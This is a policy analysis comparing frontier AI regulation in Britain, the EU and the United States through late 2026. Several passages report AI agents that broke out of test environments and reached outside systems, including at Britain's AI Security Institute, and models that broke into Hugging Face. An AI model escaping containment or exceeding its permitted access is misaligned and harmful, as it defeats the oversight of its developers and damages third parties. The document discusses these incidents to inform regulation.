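In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government accepted that the most capable AI models would eventually need binding rules, but wanted to understand the risks better first. Labour won that year's election after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing such models. The new government repeated the aim in July's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but named no bill. That autumn Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make companies' voluntary commitments, such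 as those made at Seoul, legally binding. The bill did not appear, and press reports in 2025 attributed the delay partly to the government's wish to stay aligned with the new Trump administration.

The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 revived the question. *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described agents that had broken out of test environments and reached outside systems. One incident had happened at Britain's AI Security Institute. Narayan argued that known security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and he relied on official guidance, the institute's research and a pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

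Publishing more advice may not be enough if developers already had effective measures and did not use them. Narayan also reported that every organization the agents affected had met its own country's cybersecurity standards. The cyber bill is aimed at essential services such as hospitals and power companies, which would be among the victims of such an incident, but the failures he described occurred at the organizations running the agents.

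In October the government moved closer to regulating AI developers. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, after almost no parliamentary scrutiny. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen, with industry consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Both descriptions can be accurate,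 because a broad power may do little until ministers write the regulations.

A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, and the committee pointed out that this does not guarantee early access to new models or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

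The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on December 6. He told the BBC that passing one risked losing access to the best models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and thought no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

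The available figures only modestly support Reynolds's argument. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's extra four percentage points are a rough upper limit on the effect of its AI Act, since EU privacy and competition law probably account for some of them. But the figures cover past releases, and companies might react more strongly to compulsory testing. Australia's planned law should provide better evidence, since Australia is a smaller market than Britain and intends to require independent evaluation.

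### The European Union's code

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. CSIS points out that the EU can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk, and that the Act covers risks the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

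The Act does not explain how much testing is enough or how a company should decide that a risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, supplies that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The theft of model weights in a serious security breach counts as an incident, whereas under California's SB 53 it counts only if it leads to death or injury.

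About two dozen organizations had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Refusing does not release a company from the Act:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
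|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | The same |
| Way of showing compliance | Following the Code | Its own methods, which it must explain, for example by comparing them with the Code |
| Supervision | The Commission mainly checks whether it follows the Code | It can expect more requests for information |
| Fines | The Commission may count its commitments in its favor | No such credit |

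For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules, because its enforcement powers only took effect on August 2, 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, access and evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

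The Commission also opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on these models, and whistleblowers. It may need these channels to learn about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had already applied for almost a year, although a company could argue that this one fell outside the Act's definition.

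Staffing and a transition period limit what the AI Office can enforce for now. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Sandboxes under the AI Act

The Act also requires every EU country to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for AI, alone or with other countries. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops or tests its system under supervision. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use to help show that its product complies. Authorities must also publish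 annual reports on their sandboxes, a requirement that many of the pilots since 2016 lacked.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, moved the deadline for the national sandboxes from August 2, 2026 to August 2027. Many governments were behind on more basic tasks. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervision, but by March 2026 only eight had done so, Gao reports.

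Spain created a sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the EU AI Act had passed, and in 2025 chose 12 high-risk AI systems for it. Because the Act's rules for such systems did not yet apply, the sandbox had no rules to suspend. Participants practiced meeting the future requirements with officials' help, so the exercise was more a process pilot than a sandbox in the usual sense. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency published 16 guides based on the work, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. The guides give companies practical help, but they are not binding and contain no measurements of whether the requirements make AI systems safer.

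### Does a code need a statute behind it?

Companies have signed voluntary codes both with and without a related law, so a statute is not necessary to get signatures. A statute matters more for companies that refuse to sign. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but turned down the EU Code, and the AI Act still binds it. A company that declined to sign Canada's code had no comparable obligations.

Governments also find it harder to drop AI rules once they are law. Ministers in Canada and Britain could abandon or postpone their plans by not introducing a bill, and the Australian government needed only a policy document to do the same. But European politicians who wanted to soften the AI Act had to pass another law.

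But the EU could pass its Act only because supporters of regulation had already won the political argument, which they nearly lost. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the models that underlie AI products to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. If they had succeeded, the EU would have had much the same arrangement as Canada. The EU is also a larger market than any of the other three, so its legislators had less reason to fear that companies would stay away. Because the four cases differ in politics, timing and size, comparing them cannot show how much of the EU's result came from the statute.

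Comparing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, avoids some of these differences. The Omnibus kept the timetable for enforcing the model duties but postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Lobbying may have mattered too, since the high-risk rules affect far more European businesses. Still, both sets of rules had the same statute behind them, and only the model duties, which already had a finished Code, stayed on schedule.

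## Voluntary model testing in Washington, 2026

One day before the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, US agencies reached their deadline to design a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their most capable models before release. President Trump had told the agencies to create it. Although voluntary, the scheme was a marked change for an administration that had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting order on its first day.

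### How one model changed the administration's position

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Citing its hacking ability, the company released it only to selected organizations, which would use it to secure their software. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026), the model could both find flaws and work out how to exploit them, which shortens the time attackers need. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less certain gain in finding them.

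The Mythos announcement had a clearer effect on officials. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had mostly dealt with the subject by trying to preempt state safety laws. Its statements and actions changed noticeably after the announcement. The announcement probably had more effect than earlier warnings because the danger was concrete and security agencies were already responsible for preventing cyberattacks.

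### What CAISI and the developers agreed

That spring CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with more AI developers. It also renegotiated its existing partnerships, which dated back to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, developers let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, and CAISI also researches how to measure what the models can do.

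ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. Testing the ordinary version shows how well the refusals work, but evaluators need the unrestricted version to see what someone who stole the model could do with it.

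As in 2024, CAISI cannot stop a release, whatever it finds.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2. Burg and Worcester (2026) report in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* that he had postponed an earlier draft weeks before, and SiliconANGLE described the signed version as scaled back. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, describes national security and anti-regulation factions within the administration. Disagreement between them is the most likely reason for the delay and the weaker text.

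The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
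3. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early and strengthen their defenses.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

News reports such as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) placed the 30 days before broader release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) places them before the release to trusted partners, which would let the review start earlier. Either way, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed a week of testing would still comply with the order.

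Trump's order offers officials access to AI models but requires nothing, whereas Biden's required reports without giving officials access. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes Trump's order as stating that its section on frontier models creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer gave up little legally, since no statute allows a president to license AI models, but it would make it harder for an agency to treat the voluntary review as an obligation later.

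Lawyers still advised companies to take the request seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the government's 30 days in their release schedules, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. That overlooks CAISI's agreements, but the order brought in the NSA, which has far more experience of hacking than a standards agency.

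### After the August deadline

In October, ten weeks after the deadline, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the order provided no public definition of a covered frontier model and that there were still no established criteria for selecting trusted partners. The most visible activity had moved to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and to a new nonbinding accord on AI safety, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign the accord.

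At its first meeting, in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told one official to set up a way for companies to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). On December 3 it agreed deadlines with the six signatories. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the month each company must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Companies face no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

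The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, so by January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The dates do not make that auditor independent, however. The Federation of American Scientists had complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select, and an auditor hired under the accord is such a vendor. Still, companies that hire one now will be ready sooner for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

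### Can the scheme produce evidence for Congress?

The number of tests is probably not the main obstacle, as it was in the FDA's precertification pilot. Suppose developers' own tests overlook a dangerous hacking ability in one model out of ten, and government testers always catch it. After 29 reviews, the chance that the government had found at least one such case would be

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

If developers overlooked a dangerous ability in one model out of 20, the government would need to review 59 models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring, but some may have covered the same model, and successive models from one company are not independent of one another. Within a year or two, the agencies could plausibly show whether outside testing finds dangers that companies miss, which is the fact most relevant to whether Congress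 should make testing compulsory.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. Classifying the benchmarks makes sense, since a published test of hacking skill could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Members of Congress can read classified findings but cannot quote them in a debate, and outside experts cannot check them.

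The order also lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody with the technical expertise to catch the agency's errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already hold government contracts, have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Involving them would add time and cost to each review, and the extra time would be a problem if the government has only 30 days.

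Officials will also learn little from the results about developers that don't take part, and they have not committed to what they would do if the reviews went well or badly. They could fix much of this without a new law. Testers could record how many days they needed for each model, whether they found a danger the developer had missed, and what the developer changed before release, then give Congress the totals without revealing any test questions.

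The timing of the review is harder to fix. The agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 were already running inside the organizations testing them, so a review shortly before release comes too late to prevent such an accident.

### Three bills, one regulator

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills before Congress in December 2026. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23 with four cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, expressed some surprise that this came only seven weeks after the draft.

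The July bill would have let the government suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states in charge of how people use AI. Those three subjects are most of what California, New York and Illinois regulate in frontier AI. Bullock had called the original draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the harm from preempting state laws would outweigh its benefits.

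In November, Trahan released a revised version of the July bill that sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train its own more powerful successors. That same week, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The July bill might have blocked the monitors, but the revised one would not.

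Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

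| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Beyer, Maloy |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before every release | Commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | A model must win approval | Models must meet standards the government sets |
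| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the others in what happens when the regulator does nothing. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays every release. If the regulator instead has a power to block, models are released unless it acts, and its slowness can let a dangerous one through. Hashim and colleagues think licensing would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary review works more like an approval than the June order states.

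The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and it would have government staff test models before companies use them internally, which addresses the timing problem in the June order. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

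The choice of tester depends partly on who could do the work now. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that no independent private market for AI testing exists yet, so the government has to do the testing at first and can hand it over gradually. This argument favors the SAFE AI Act, but CAISI would need many more experienced staff to place evaluators in every major company, and it has had trouble keeping a director. A mixed system that starts with federally funded research centers might be quicker to build than a purely governmental or purely private one.

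### The dispute over compulsion

Many of the people asking for stricter rules work for the companies that would have to follow them. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were more concerned about AI speeding up the development of new models than about testing finished ones.

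Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for frontier developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, a different kind of delay from the 30 days of access in Trump's order. Amodei opposes a general pause.

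David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself. The charge has some basis in an earlier proposal, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress and that Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and federal law would override some state AI laws.

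The draft borrowed its numbers from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, but the draft would use them to limit when the government could act. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is plausible, because a court could read a list of permitted grounds as ruling out all others. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June.

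Sacks's charge fits the November plan less well. A power to block training would apply to Anthropic's own models, and a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for evaluators in its offices. His argument is stronger on cost, because a company of Anthropic's size can bear the fixed cost of assessments more easily than a new competitor can. Congress could address this as California did, by applying most duties only to developers with large revenues.

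### The votes

None of the three bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The next Congress will be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of 259–173 or better in the House and 56–44 in the Senate.

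Democrats will still need at least four Republicans in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far. Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", so some Republicans may vote for a bill because it protects state law. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

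Even if the SAFE AI Act had the votes to pass, delay would be harmful because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. If Congress passed the bill and the president signed it on the first day of the new session, the measures with the 18-month wait would begin in July 2028.
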